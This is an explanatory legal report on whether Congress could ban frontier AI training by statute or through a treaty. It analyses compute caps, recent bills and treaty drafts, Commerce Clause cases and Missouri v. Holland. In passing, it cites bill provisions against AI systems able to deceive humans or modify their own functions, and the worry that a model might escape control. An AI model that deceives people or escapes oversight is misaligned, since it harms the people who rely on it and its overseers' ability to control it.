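# Treaty power and constitutional limits on banning frontier AI development in the United States

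## What a ban on frontier training would do, and the legal terms it raises

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have the United States forbid private companies and researchers from training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some would do this through an ordinary act of Congress, and others through a treaty with China and other countries, which Congress would then carry out at home. No court has ruled on a ban of this kind, so lawyers predicting how one would fare have to argue from cases about other subjects, including migratory birds, chemical weapons and encryption software. They disagree about whether the federal government has the power to impose such a ban and whether, even if it does, the ban would violate constitutional rights.

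### What the ban would stop

A present-day AI model consists mostly of numbers called *weights*. An automated process called *training* runs examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions of weights per model. The weights determine what the model does and fit in a file, so anyone with a copy and the chips to run it can use the model. *Frontier training* is the computation that produces a model at least as capable as the best existing models.

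A law against frontier training needs something to measure, and the usual choice is the amount of arithmetic. A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations that may go into training one model. The technical literature calls these floating-point operations, or FLOP. The numbers are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by twenty-five zeros. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips running at half that speed would take a little over three weeks.

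A ban would affect few organizations because frontier development takes thousands of specialized and expensive chips, as Scher and colleagues point out. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* estimates that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Individuals rarely own that many, and sixteen would need twenty years to perform 10^25 operations. A hospital that trains a small model on its own scans would stay far below the threshold. In the United States, the organizations that come near it are private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A treaty on frontier training would therefore restrain companies that did not sign it, own what they build, and can sue. A missile treaty, by comparison, mostly restrains the governments that sign it, since they own the missiles.

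The cap limits the number of operations as a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. Drafters can lower the cap as methods improve, or they can try to stop the methods from improving. Either remedy raises constitutional problems that a fixed cap does not.

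### Proposals so far

The closest thing to a ban in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on September 23, 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that is well beyond humans at all intellectual tasks. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines it as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying a system that meets either definition. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a broader first definition, which also covered systems that match human performance or that someone could easily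 modify to match it.

The bill would also ban some systems that fall short of superintelligence. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, counts six such traits in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and notes that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. The sponsors' own press release described the models of September 2026 as able to automate research and to hack. Schlangen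 concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. That conclusion is hard to avoid on the wording quoted, although Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

The bill's temporary pause instead depends on a count of operations. It would start at once for "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness, not intent. Sanders and Casar liken the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as the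 forced dissolution of the company, and would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when that Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats then take control of both houses, Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Casar wants the new Congress to take up a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. President Donald Trump could veto either bill. In September he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

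The Sanders-Casar bill would also have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have drafted what such an agreement might contain. They want a treaty because they think a national ban would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would require approval and monitoring, while training below 10^22 would require neither.

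The upper limit is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear. Two freely downloadable models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), already exceed it. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones, check what they compute, and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing models.

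The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, has fuller legal language and a different governance structure. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, so later tuning of an existing model counts and has its own, lower limit of 10^23 operations. An international agency would run the system under a council of fifteen states, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The agency's director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but keeping the change beyond thirty days would require a majority of the council. Any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers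 are guesses. The draft therefore carries little weight as a legal text, but it shows how extensive a system people who want a verifiable ban think they need.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants something milder than a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government would gain the power to block risky training. The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has voluntarily begun with a 14-day wait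 and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The power to block a particular training run is closer to a licensing scheme than to a ban, but a company whose run was blocked would still raise many of the same objections in court.

### The sample statute

An invented law makes a better running example for testing the law than any of these texts. The permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill depends on disputable judgments about what a system can do, the MIRI drafts address governments, and Amodei's proposal is an outline. Suppose that the United States joins a treaty whose parties promise to prevent private frontier training on their territory, and that Congress passes an act to carry it out. This act, the *sample statute*, has six clauses.

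1. No private person or company may train a model with more than 10^25 operations, counting all the training the model has ever received. A knowing violation is a felony and carries up to 20 years in prison.
2. Clause 1 does not apply to one international developer, which the parties to the treaty jointly own and control.
3. Whoever holds the weights of a model above the cap must, within 90 days, hand them to the federal government to keep under seal or destroy them in the presence of federal officers. The statute offers no payment.
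4. No one may publish, or pass to another person, a training method that appears on a list kept by the Secretary of Commerce.
5. Federal inspectors, together with staff of an international agency, may enter any data center with more AI computing capacity than sixteen H100s, at any time and without a warrant, and examine what its chips have computed.
6. The international agency may lower the cap. The new figure binds everyone in the United States thirty days after the agency announces it, without a vote in Congress.

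Most of these provisions are based on real proposals. The cap and the prison term come from the Sanders-Casar bill, though clause 1 requires knowledge and the bill requires only recklessness. The size of data center that inspectors may enter comes from the treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, and the agency's power over the cap is loosely based on the same draft. Clause 2 draws on some writers' proposal to replace the race between companies with a single joint international project, an option that Scher and colleagues mention but do not favor. Clause 3 is harsher than anything in the two main proposals. MIRI's agreement would leave existing models in use, and the destruction power in the sponsors' summary covers only superintelligence, but clause 3 would take every model above the cap from a company, including any it already sells to customers.

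A careful drafter would soften some of these clauses, for example by requiring a warrant in clause 5, offering compensation in clause 3, and sending each new figure under clause 6 back to Congress. The statute deliberately omits these changes so that this report can examine which of them the Constitution requires and which are only good policy.

### The law a reader needs

Congress may legislate only under the powers listed in the Constitution, mostly in Article I, Section 8. These *enumerated powers* include regulating commerce with foreign nations and among the states, and making laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the other powers, including those that belong to the president. Anyone defending clause 1 in court must therefore name the power that supports it. State legislatures don't need an enumerated power, so California could ban frontier training within its borders, although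 other parts of the Constitution or a federal law might still prevent it.

In international law any binding agreement between states counts as a treaty. American law is pickier, and distinguishes agreements by who approves them:

- An *Article II treaty* is an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. If all hundred attend, that means 67 votes, and the House of Representatives has no say.
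- A *congressional-executive agreement* rests on ordinary majorities in both houses, which authorize it beforehand or approve it afterwards. Modern trade agreements usually take this form.
- A *sole executive agreement* is one that the president makes on the president's own constitutional authority, as in the 1981 settlement with Iran that freed the American hostages in Tehran.

All three can bind the United States toward other countries, but their effect inside the country is harder to determine. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, the federal laws made under it and the treaties of the United States "the supreme Law of the Land", which state judges must follow. If Texas passed a law inviting companies to train above the cap, the sample statute would override it, provided the statute is itself valid. Some treaties operate as law in American courts without further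 action by Congress, while others need an *implementing statute*, an act of Congress that carries them out, as the sample statute does.

A law that the government has the power to enact can still fail because it violates a constitutional right. The First Amendment protects speech, the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Especially in speech cases, judges compare a law's purpose with its means, using one of three levels of scrutiny. Under *strict scrutiny*, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, it must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. A law that affects no specially protected right gets only *rational-basis review*. It must be a reasonable way to reach a legitimate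 end, and almost every law passes.

Suppose a cap of 10^26 operations would have protected the public just as well as a cap of 10^25. Under rational-basis review, this would hardly matter, because Congress may choose an imprecise rule. Under strict scrutiny, the government would lose because a less restrictive rule was available. Under intermediate scrutiny, the judge would ask how much more speech the stricter cap burdened, and the case could go either way. This assumes that training a model involves speech, which is disputed.

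The result also depends on how the challenger frames the case. A *facial* challenge attacks a law as a whole, while an *as-applied* challenge attacks only its use against a particular person. Facial challenges are hard to win because *United States v. Salerno* (1987) requires the challenger to show that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid. Speech cases are somewhat easier, because a court may strike down a law if a substantial number of its applications violate the First Amendment, compared with its legitimate ones. For example, a professor who wants to publish a listed method in a journal might win an as-applied challenge to clause 4, but the clause would remain in force against an engineer who sells the same method to a foreign laboratory. Courts can also strike down one clause and keep the rest if they conclude that Congress would have wanted that, so the cap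 could survive even if clause 4 did not.

### Four views of the ban

One view is that Congress can ban frontier training without a treaty, under its power over commerce and its other enumerated powers. Another is that a treaty can supply whatever power Congress lacks. Defenders of this view rely on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain. Opponents of that reading argue that a treaty cannot expand Congress's powers, because an agreement with a foreign government should not give the federal government authority that the Constitution withheld. A further view is that building an AI model is a form of protected expression, so a ban must satisfy the First Amendment whatever power it rests on.

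A person can hold more than one of these views, since only the two about what treaties add to federal power contradict each other. Someone who thinks the commerce power already covers clause 1 can accept either of those two and reach the same conclusion about the cap. That person may also believe that the First Amendment forbids the ban. For example, Congress may regulate the newspaper trade because newspapers cross state lines, but it still may not censor them.

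## The view that Congress can ban frontier training without a treaty

Congress has banned the manufacture of many things by ordinary statute, including heroin, biological weapons and certain plastic explosives. It usually relies on the Commerce Clause, which gives it power over trade. Senator Sanders evidently thinks the clause covers AI too. His March 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes further AI laws, and it doesn't rely on a treaty. The argument for federal power is very strong against a company that trains a model to sell it, and weaker, though probably still good enough, against a university that keeps the model it trains.

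### Chips, cloud services and model sales

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court identified three categories that Congress may regulate under the Commerce Clause: the channels of interstate commerce; its instrumentalities, along with the people and things that move in it; and activities that substantially affect it.

Channels are the routes that trade takes, such as highways, rivers and, according to several federal appeals courts, the internet. Most frontier models reach customers over the internet. An Ohio law firm that pays OpenAI for access sends its questions to a data center that may be in another state, and Congress could forbid that sale if the model exceeds the cap. It could also stop a Seattle cloud company from renting its Virginia chips to a Texas start-up for a forbidden training run, because the rental is interstate trade.

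Chips belong to the second category, as things that move in commerce. Nvidia designs the H100 in California and a Taiwanese company makes it, so practically every H100 in the United States has crossed a border. Congress often uses such crossings as a basis for regulating local conduct. After *Lopez* struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, Congress reenacted the ban for guns that have moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affect it, and lower courts have upheld the new version. Clause 1 of the sample statute could use similar wording to cover only training on chips that have crossed a state or national border, which would exempt almost nobody. But the Supreme Court hasn't settled whether a past crossing is always enough, so a careful lawyer wouldn't rest the whole ban on it.

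The third category has to cover training itself, which happens inside a building and involves no buying or selling while it runs. Much of the argument that AI development is interstate by nature comes from people who want Congress to stop the states from regulating it. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* points out that laboratories collect training data from across the internet, use data centers around the country and abroad, and produce files that have no fixed location. Kevin Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that one state's rules on frontier development could deny a product to all Americans. According to MBHB's *Constitutional Collision*, the 2026 National AI Framework, a federal plan that would leave the states little room to regulate AI development, calls it "inherently interstate". Anyone who accepts these arguments will struggle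 to deny that Congress could ban frontier training, because the Court has held since a 1903 case about lottery tickets that the power to regulate commerce includes the power to prohibit it.

### Wheat and marijuana

Two cases show how Congress's power over interstate trade can reach something that nobody trades. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the farmer Roscoe Filburn challenged a 1938 law that limited wheat production to keep prices up. The law allowed him 11.1 acres of wheat, but he sowed 23 and said he would use the extra wheat on his own farm. A teaching summary from USC presents his side with the analogy that, on the government's reasoning, a man who makes radios could not use one at home and would have to buy one from a competitor.

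The justices unanimously ruled against Filburn. A farmer who grows wheat for his own use doesn't buy any, which lowers demand, and he may sell his wheat if prices rise. Thousands of farms doing this together affect the national price even though one alone doesn't, so Congress could limit all of them, including Filburn's.

*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) applied this reasoning to a complete ban. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 forbids anyone to grow or possess marijuana outside approved research, but California let patients use it on a doctor's recommendation. Diane Monson grew six plants for her own use, and federal agents destroyed them in 2002 even though county officials had found them lawful under state law. Angel Raich got hers free from two caregivers who grew it locally. The Court held 6–3 that Congress could ban both women's marijuana, even though none of it was for sale.

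Justice John Paul Stevens began with the large national market in marijuana, which counted as a market even though it was illegal. Homegrown marijuana is the same product, so high demand would tend to draw some of it into that market, and the police could not tell it from the rest. Exempting home growers would therefore leave a gap in the ban. The Court also refused to exempt Monson's plants individually, because Congress may regulate a whole class of activity once the class as a whole affects interstate commerce. The justices asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for thinking that home growing had a substantial effect on interstate commerce, and did not decide for themselves whether it did.

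This last point matters for AI because predictions about what a model will do to the economy are uncertain, and judges are poorly equipped to make them. Congress doesn't have to put its reasons in the statute, although the Court in *Raich* described findings as helpful when the link to commerce isn't obvious. The data center bill's drafters seem to have missed the value of such findings, since the bill's findings quote Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and others at length on the dangers of AI but never mention interstate commerce.

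Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result for a different reason. In his view, the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress regulate local activity that isn't economic and has no substantial effect on commerce, if a wider regulation of an interstate market would fail otherwise. Congress has this power only when it is actually regulating an interstate market.

### A university that never releases its model

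Suppose that a private university in Ohio trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations on its own chips. It studies the model, keeps the weights on one guarded server, and never sells or shares access. (A state university would escape clause 1 altogether, since the clause covers only private persons and companies. A drafter who noticed would fix that.)

The university can point to a real difference from *Raich*. Marijuana and wheat are fungible, meaning one grower's crop will do as well as another's, but models are not. The university may have built its model to study how training works, and perhaps no customer would want it. The model also doesn't compete with OpenAI's models the way Filburn's wheat competed with everyone else's.

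But the risk of diversion is greater than it was with marijuana, because a stolen copy of the weights can supply any number of users without running out. Scalia described homegrown marijuana as "never more than an instant from the interstate market", and this is at least as true of a file. An exemption would also be easy to abuse, because a company could pay a university to do the training and call it research. Inspectors looking at what the chips had computed would have trouble telling this from real research.

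The scale of the project also makes it hard to call noneconomic. A thousand H100s running at half speed would need about fifteen months to perform that many operations. At the 2025 price given in *If Anyone Builds It*, the chips alone would cost about $31 million. Buying that equipment and paying people to run it is much more clearly economic activity than growing six plants in a garden. Under current law, the university would very probably lose.

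Much would depend on how Congress wrote the rest of the statute. The government could not use Scalia's argument to defend a law that did nothing but make training a crime. The sample statute would be easier to defend because it also covers existing weights, training methods and data centers, but none of its six clauses covers selling access to a model. Congress could easily add a ban on such sales across state lines, which clause 1 would then help to enforce. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor complained in her dissent that *Raich* reduced the limits on federal power to little more than a drafting guide, and that is roughly true for this statute.

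### Guns, violence and health insurance

Opponents of federal power can cite three modern Supreme Court decisions. *Lopez* struck down a federal law against having a gun near a school. The government argued that guns lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs and harms education, which in turn harms the economy. The Court rejected this argument because the same reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything. *United States v. Morrison* (2000) struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. Congress had made detailed findings about the cost of such violence, but the Court held that the violence itself was not economic activity.

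A company challenging the cap could argue that Congress is doing the same thing again. The ban is meant to address the risk that a very capable model might escape control or help someone build a weapon, and the harm to commerce would come only after a long series of events. But the government doesn't need to rely on that series of events. Training is how an industry makes its product, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) puts private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024 alone. Congress may regulate such an industry for reasons unrelated to trade, as it did when it used the commerce power to ban racial discrimination by hotels. Government lawyers would still be wise to focus on the market for models when they defend Congress's power, and to discuss catastrophic risks in the parts of the case that concern rights.

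*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned the requirement that most Americans have health insurance or pay a penalty. Five justices concluded that the commerce power did not support the requirement, because Congress can regulate people who are engaged in commerce but cannot force others to enter it. A different majority upheld the penalty as a tax. Clause 1 avoids this objection because a cap forbids companies from doing something. Clause 3 looks more vulnerable, since a company that did nothing for 90 days would break the law, but that company made the weights in the course of its business, and bans on possessing contraband have always required owners to get rid of what they have. *NFIB* would be a serious obstacle only if Congress ordered companies to do something new, such as build safer models for the government.

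All three decisions reflect a broader complaint, which Justice Clarence Thomas made in his *Raich* dissent when he wrote that if Congress could regulate Monson's plants, it could regulate virtually anything. The Manhattan Institute makes the same point about liquor that people distill at home and drink themselves. The complaint has force against *Raich* but less against a compute cap, which would affect a few very large buyers of specialized equipment and could survive even if the Court put ordinary household activity beyond Congress's reach.

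### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

*Raich* remains good law, and the Supreme Court recently declined a chance to narrow it. Justice Thomas wrote in 2021 that later federal policy on marijuana had greatly undermined the decision's reasoning, as NORML's *SCOTUS* (2025) recounts. Four Massachusetts cannabis growers then asked the courts to exempt marijuana that stays within one state from the federal ban. The First Circuit ruled against them, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear their appeal, JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws* (2025) reports. Harris Sliwoski's *Canna Provisions v. Bondi* notes that the Court gave no reasons and that no justice dissented. The refusal doesn't endorse *Raich*, but it does mean that fewer than the required four justices voted to hear the case.

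The new opportunity comes from a challenge to an 1868 law against distilling liquor at home. A Texas district court held in 2024 that neither the taxing power nor the commerce power supports the law, according to Husch Blackwell's *Home Distilling in the United States*. The Fifth Circuit affirmed on April 10, 2026, but did not consider the Commerce Clause, as Somin (2026) points out in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*. Eleven days later, the Sixth Circuit upheld the same law as a way to collect the tax on alcohol. On October 19, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the ban is constitutional, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor* (2026).

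The *Ream Cert Petition* (2026), filed by John Ream, the hobbyist who lost in the Sixth Circuit, asks the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich*, or at least to hold that the commerce power doesn't reach local, noncommercial conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice's *McNutt cert petition* (2026), filed in the Texas case, asks only about the taxing power, and a ruling on that ground would leave *Raich* in place. If the Court adopted Ream's narrower rule, the university in Ohio would have a much better case, but OpenAI would not, because it trains models for sale.

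### Alcohol and drugs

The country banned alcohol by constitutional amendment rather than by statute mostly because the Supreme Court then read Congress's power over commerce more narrowly than it does now. When the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in 1919, the Court treated manufacture as a step that came before commerce. A year earlier, in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, it had struck down a law that kept the products of child labor out of interstate trade. Congress could stop beer at a state border, but in peacetime it probably could not close a brewery that sold only within its own state. Campaigners also wanted a ban that the next Congress could not repeal.

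Federal drug law began under the same limits. *Raich* traces it from a labeling law in 1906 to taxes and registration for opiates and cocaine in 1914 and for marijuana in 1937. The marijuana tax and its paperwork were so burdensome that they practically ended the legal trade without formally banning the drug. By 1942 the Court had overruled *Hammer* and decided *Wickard*, so Congress no longer needed an amendment when it banned marijuana outright in 1970. A ban on frontier training depends on the same change in doctrine. If the Court went back to the law of 1918, the ban would fall, but so would much of modern federal regulation, which is one reason to doubt that the Court will go back.

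Congress could also return to the older method of putting a ruinous tax on training above the cap, but it could not use the taxing power to punish the training itself. The Journal of Accountancy's *Sixth Circuit holds home distilling ban is constitutional* quotes the rule from *NFIB* that the taxing power extends to making people pay money into the Treasury and "no more". The 20-year prison term in clause 1 therefore needs to rest on the commerce power or another constitutional power.

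### The atomic monopoly

The closest precedent for the sample statute as a whole is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the only lawful owner of plants that produced it. The act exempted research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, a limit much like a compute cap. Congress thus used a statute to close a field of technology to private enterprise and give it to a single public body. Clauses 1 and 2 would do something similar for frontier training, except that the public body would be international.

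Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 because it wanted a civilian nuclear power industry. Private companies could own and run reactors under a federal license, but the government kept title to the fissionable material and leased it to them. A 1964 law let companies own the material as well, though nuclear weapons remained off limits to them.

The precedent is good evidence that Congress thought it had this power, but weaker evidence that courts would agree. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the 1946 monopoly was constitutional, though *Raich* cites the present restrictions on nuclear material as a familiar kind of commercial prohibition. Congress could also draw on its war and defense powers, which apply more clearly to bombs than to chatbots. The government had built the nuclear industry itself and had few private owners to displace. The act also promised just compensation to anyone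 whose material was taken, which clause 3 does not. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material, but they use the act mainly as a model for keeping research secret, and they concede that the means of developing AI may be much easier to get than the means of building a bomb.

### The right to pursue a trade

A company might accept that Congress has the power and still argue that the ban violates its liberty to carry on a lawful business. This argument often succeeded in the early twentieth century. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. The Court abandoned that approach in 1937, and as Mark and Scher explain, courts have since applied only rational-basis review to restrictions on economic liberty.

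Even a total ban on a trade can survive constitutional review. In *Ferguson v. Skrupa* (1963), the Court upheld a Kansas law that made it a crime for anyone except a lawyer to run a debt-adjusting business, which collects a debtor's money and pays it out to creditors. Skrupa argued that his business was useful and honest, and the Court replied that this was for the legislature to judge. A court would give OpenAI much the same answer if it argued that its models do more good than harm. The Court also upheld the Kansas law despite its exception for lawyers, so the exception for an international developer in clause 2 should not invalidate the cap.

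### What a treaty would add

If this view is right, Congress doesn't need a treaty to enact clause 1. The main reason to want one is that an American statute can't stop a Chinese company from training. A treaty would also make the ban harder to abandon. A later Congress could still repeal the statute, but repeal might break a U.S. promise to other countries.

A treaty would also give the government some protection in court. If the justices narrow *Raich*, the government could argue that clause 1 still applies to the university because the clause carries out a treaty. Relying on that argument alone would be much riskier. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a case about the law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty, prosecutors disclaimed the commerce power early on and then had to defend the law on the treaty alone. Lawyers defending the sample statute should rely on both powers from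 the start.

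## The view that a treaty can give Congress powers it otherwise lacks

The government's fallback defense of clause 1 is that the clause carries out a treaty. This defense depends on *Missouri v. Holland*, the 1920 case about migratory birds. The decision still binds lower courts, but the government has needed it so rarely that nobody knows how much legislation it would support.

### Two bird laws

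In March 1913 Congress put wild geese, ducks and other migratory birds under federal protection and told the Department of Agriculture to set seasons when hunting them was banned. In *United States v. Shauver*, Judge Jacob Trieber (1914) of Arkansas held the law unconstitutional. Government lawyers had argued that the birds were federal property, and that the nation must have power over problems the states cannot solve separately. Trieber answered that wild game belonged to the states, in trust for their people, and that the Supreme Court had rejected the idea that the national government has powers the Constitution does not list. He also rejected the lawyers' argument from the commerce power, which they had earlier conceded did not apply. If only a national law could save the birds, he wrote, the people could amend the Constitution. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (1915)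 also ruled against the law.

Senator Elihu Root had already suggested making a treaty first. The United States and Britain, acting for Canada, concluded one in August 1916. They agreed on closed seasons for birds that crossed both countries, provided food and ate insects that damaged crops. Each government also promised to adopt the necessary laws or propose them to its legislature. Congress passed a new statute in July 1918. Trieber upheld this one because of the treaty, in the case of a Memphis man accused of killing a robin, according to a 1919 press release kept by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service.

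Missouri's attorney general, Frank McAllister, went to court after Ray Holland, a federal game warden, caught him poaching, according to a Princeton casebook on *Missouri v. Holland*. Missouri claimed to own the wild birds within its borders. It also relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Missouri argued that if Congress could not regulate the birds alone, it could not do so with a treaty either. In a ruling reported as *United States v. Samples*, the trial judge agreed that the statute would be unconstitutional without the treaty, but upheld it because of the treaty.

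### Holmes's reasoning

The Supreme Court ruled against Missouri by seven votes to two in *State of Missouri v. Ray P. Holland* (1920). Writing for the majority, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out that the Tenth Amendment reserves only powers that the Constitution does not delegate. Article II delegates the power to make treaties, and Article VI makes treaties supreme law. Holmes addressed the statute in one sentence, reasoning that if the treaty was valid, the law carrying it out was valid too, as a necessary and proper means of executing the government's powers.

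Holmes did not say whether the rulings against the 1913 law were right, because he thought they could not set the limits of the treaty power. Article VI makes acts of Congress supreme when they are made "in pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties when they are made "under the authority of the United States", so a limit on acts of Congress need not limit treaties. He thought there might be urgent national matters that Congress could deal with only after a treaty, and he was reluctant to conclude that no government in the country had the power to act on them.

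Missouri had also argued that a law that would have been unconstitutional when the states ratified the first ten amendments must still be unconstitutional. Holmes replied that judges must read the Constitution in light of the country's whole experience. This is the most famous passage in the opinion, but it gives later courts little guidance.

He then reasoned that nobody possesses a wild bird, which may arrive in Missouri today and be a thousand miles away within a week. Even if the state could regulate hunting among its own people, that did not exclude federal authority. Treaties had overridden state law since the 1790s on subjects such as debts and the inheritance of land. Finally, Holmes described the national interest as "of very nearly the first magnitude" and said the country could protect it only together with another power. The birds were only passing through the state, and without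 the treaty and the statute, there might soon be no birds left.

### The limits Holmes left open

Holmes said that the treaty power might have qualifications, but he did not list them. He noted that the bird treaty did not violate any express prohibition in the Constitution, which implies that a treaty that did would be invalid. He also suggested that "the authority of the United States" might mean only the formalities required to make a treaty. In *The Treaty Makers and the Law Makers* (1959), Henkin partly blames that remark for the legend that treaties are free of all constitutional limits. The Supreme Court rejected that idea for individual rights in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). *Holland* therefore does not rebut a claim that a ban on frontier training violates free speech.

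It is less clear whether the facts about the birds were conditions of the ruling. A company could try to distinguish the case by pointing out that a data center, unlike a migratory bird, stays in one state. That argument looks weak, because the older treaties Holmes relied on had overridden state law about land, which doesn't move either. The need for another country's help applies well to frontier training, at least if Scher and colleagues are right about how quickly a Chinese company would catch up.

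### Broken treaties in the 1780s

Holmes gave almost no reason for his conclusion about the statute. Sloss (2015), in *Bond v. United States*, finds one in the history of the Articles of Confederation, under which Congress could make treaties but had to rely on the states to carry them out. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain promised to withdraw its garrisons from American territory. When John Adams complained that they were still there, the British foreign secretary replied with a list of American violations, many of them concerning debts and property owed to British subjects. John Jay, who was in charge of foreign affairs for Congress, concluded that many of the complaints were justified and that the states were mostly to blame. European governments also refused trade treaties because Congress could not guarantee that the states would comply.

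Sloss concludes that the power to carry out treaties is necessary to the power to make them, since other countries will not sign agreements they expect the United States to break. Writing about the same history, Golove and Hulsebosch (2010) argue more broadly in *A Civilized Nation* that the main purpose of the Constitution was to win the new country acceptance as an equal among the "civilized states" of Europe.

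This history is good evidence that the framers wanted treaties to bind the states. It is weaker evidence that they wanted treaties to enlarge Congress's power to legislate, because Article VI allowed courts to enforce many treaties directly. But courts could not enforce an AI ban this way. Lawyers commonly accept that a treaty cannot create a crime without an act of Congress (Henkin, 1989, *Treaties in a Constitutional Democracy*), so the prison term in clause 1 needs a statute.

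Early practice also supports the defenders. Golove (2000), in *Treaty-Making and the Nation*, traces the dispute to a 1777 debate in the Virginia legislature. Hollis (2015), in *An Intersubjective Treaty Power*, calls Golove's article the most extensive defense of *Holland*. The Jay Treaty of 1794 between the United States and Britain was a major test because it dealt with property ownership, usually a matter for the states. According to Michael Ramsey in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause*, Republicans objected that treaties could cover only subjects within Congress's own powers, and Alexander Hamilton denied it. The Senate consented to the treaty and the House paid for carrying it out, so Hamilton's side won in practice, though the founding generation had argued both positions.

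### One nation and two thirds of the Senate

Henkin disagreed with critics of *Holland* who complain that a treaty lifts a subject out of state control and makes it federal. He argued that any matter of international concern always lies within federal reach, and that the states regulate it only until the federal government acts. War similarly lets Congress regulate local activities that it would otherwise have to leave alone. On this account, the treaty power is an independent federal power, and its subjects need not fall under any other federal power.

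Henkin also suggested that *Holland* might be unnecessary, because whatever makes a subject fit for a treaty might also let Congress legislate on it under a general power over foreign affairs. If so, Congress could ban noncommercial training because of its international dangers, even without a treaty. Such a general power is hard to reconcile with the principle that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists.

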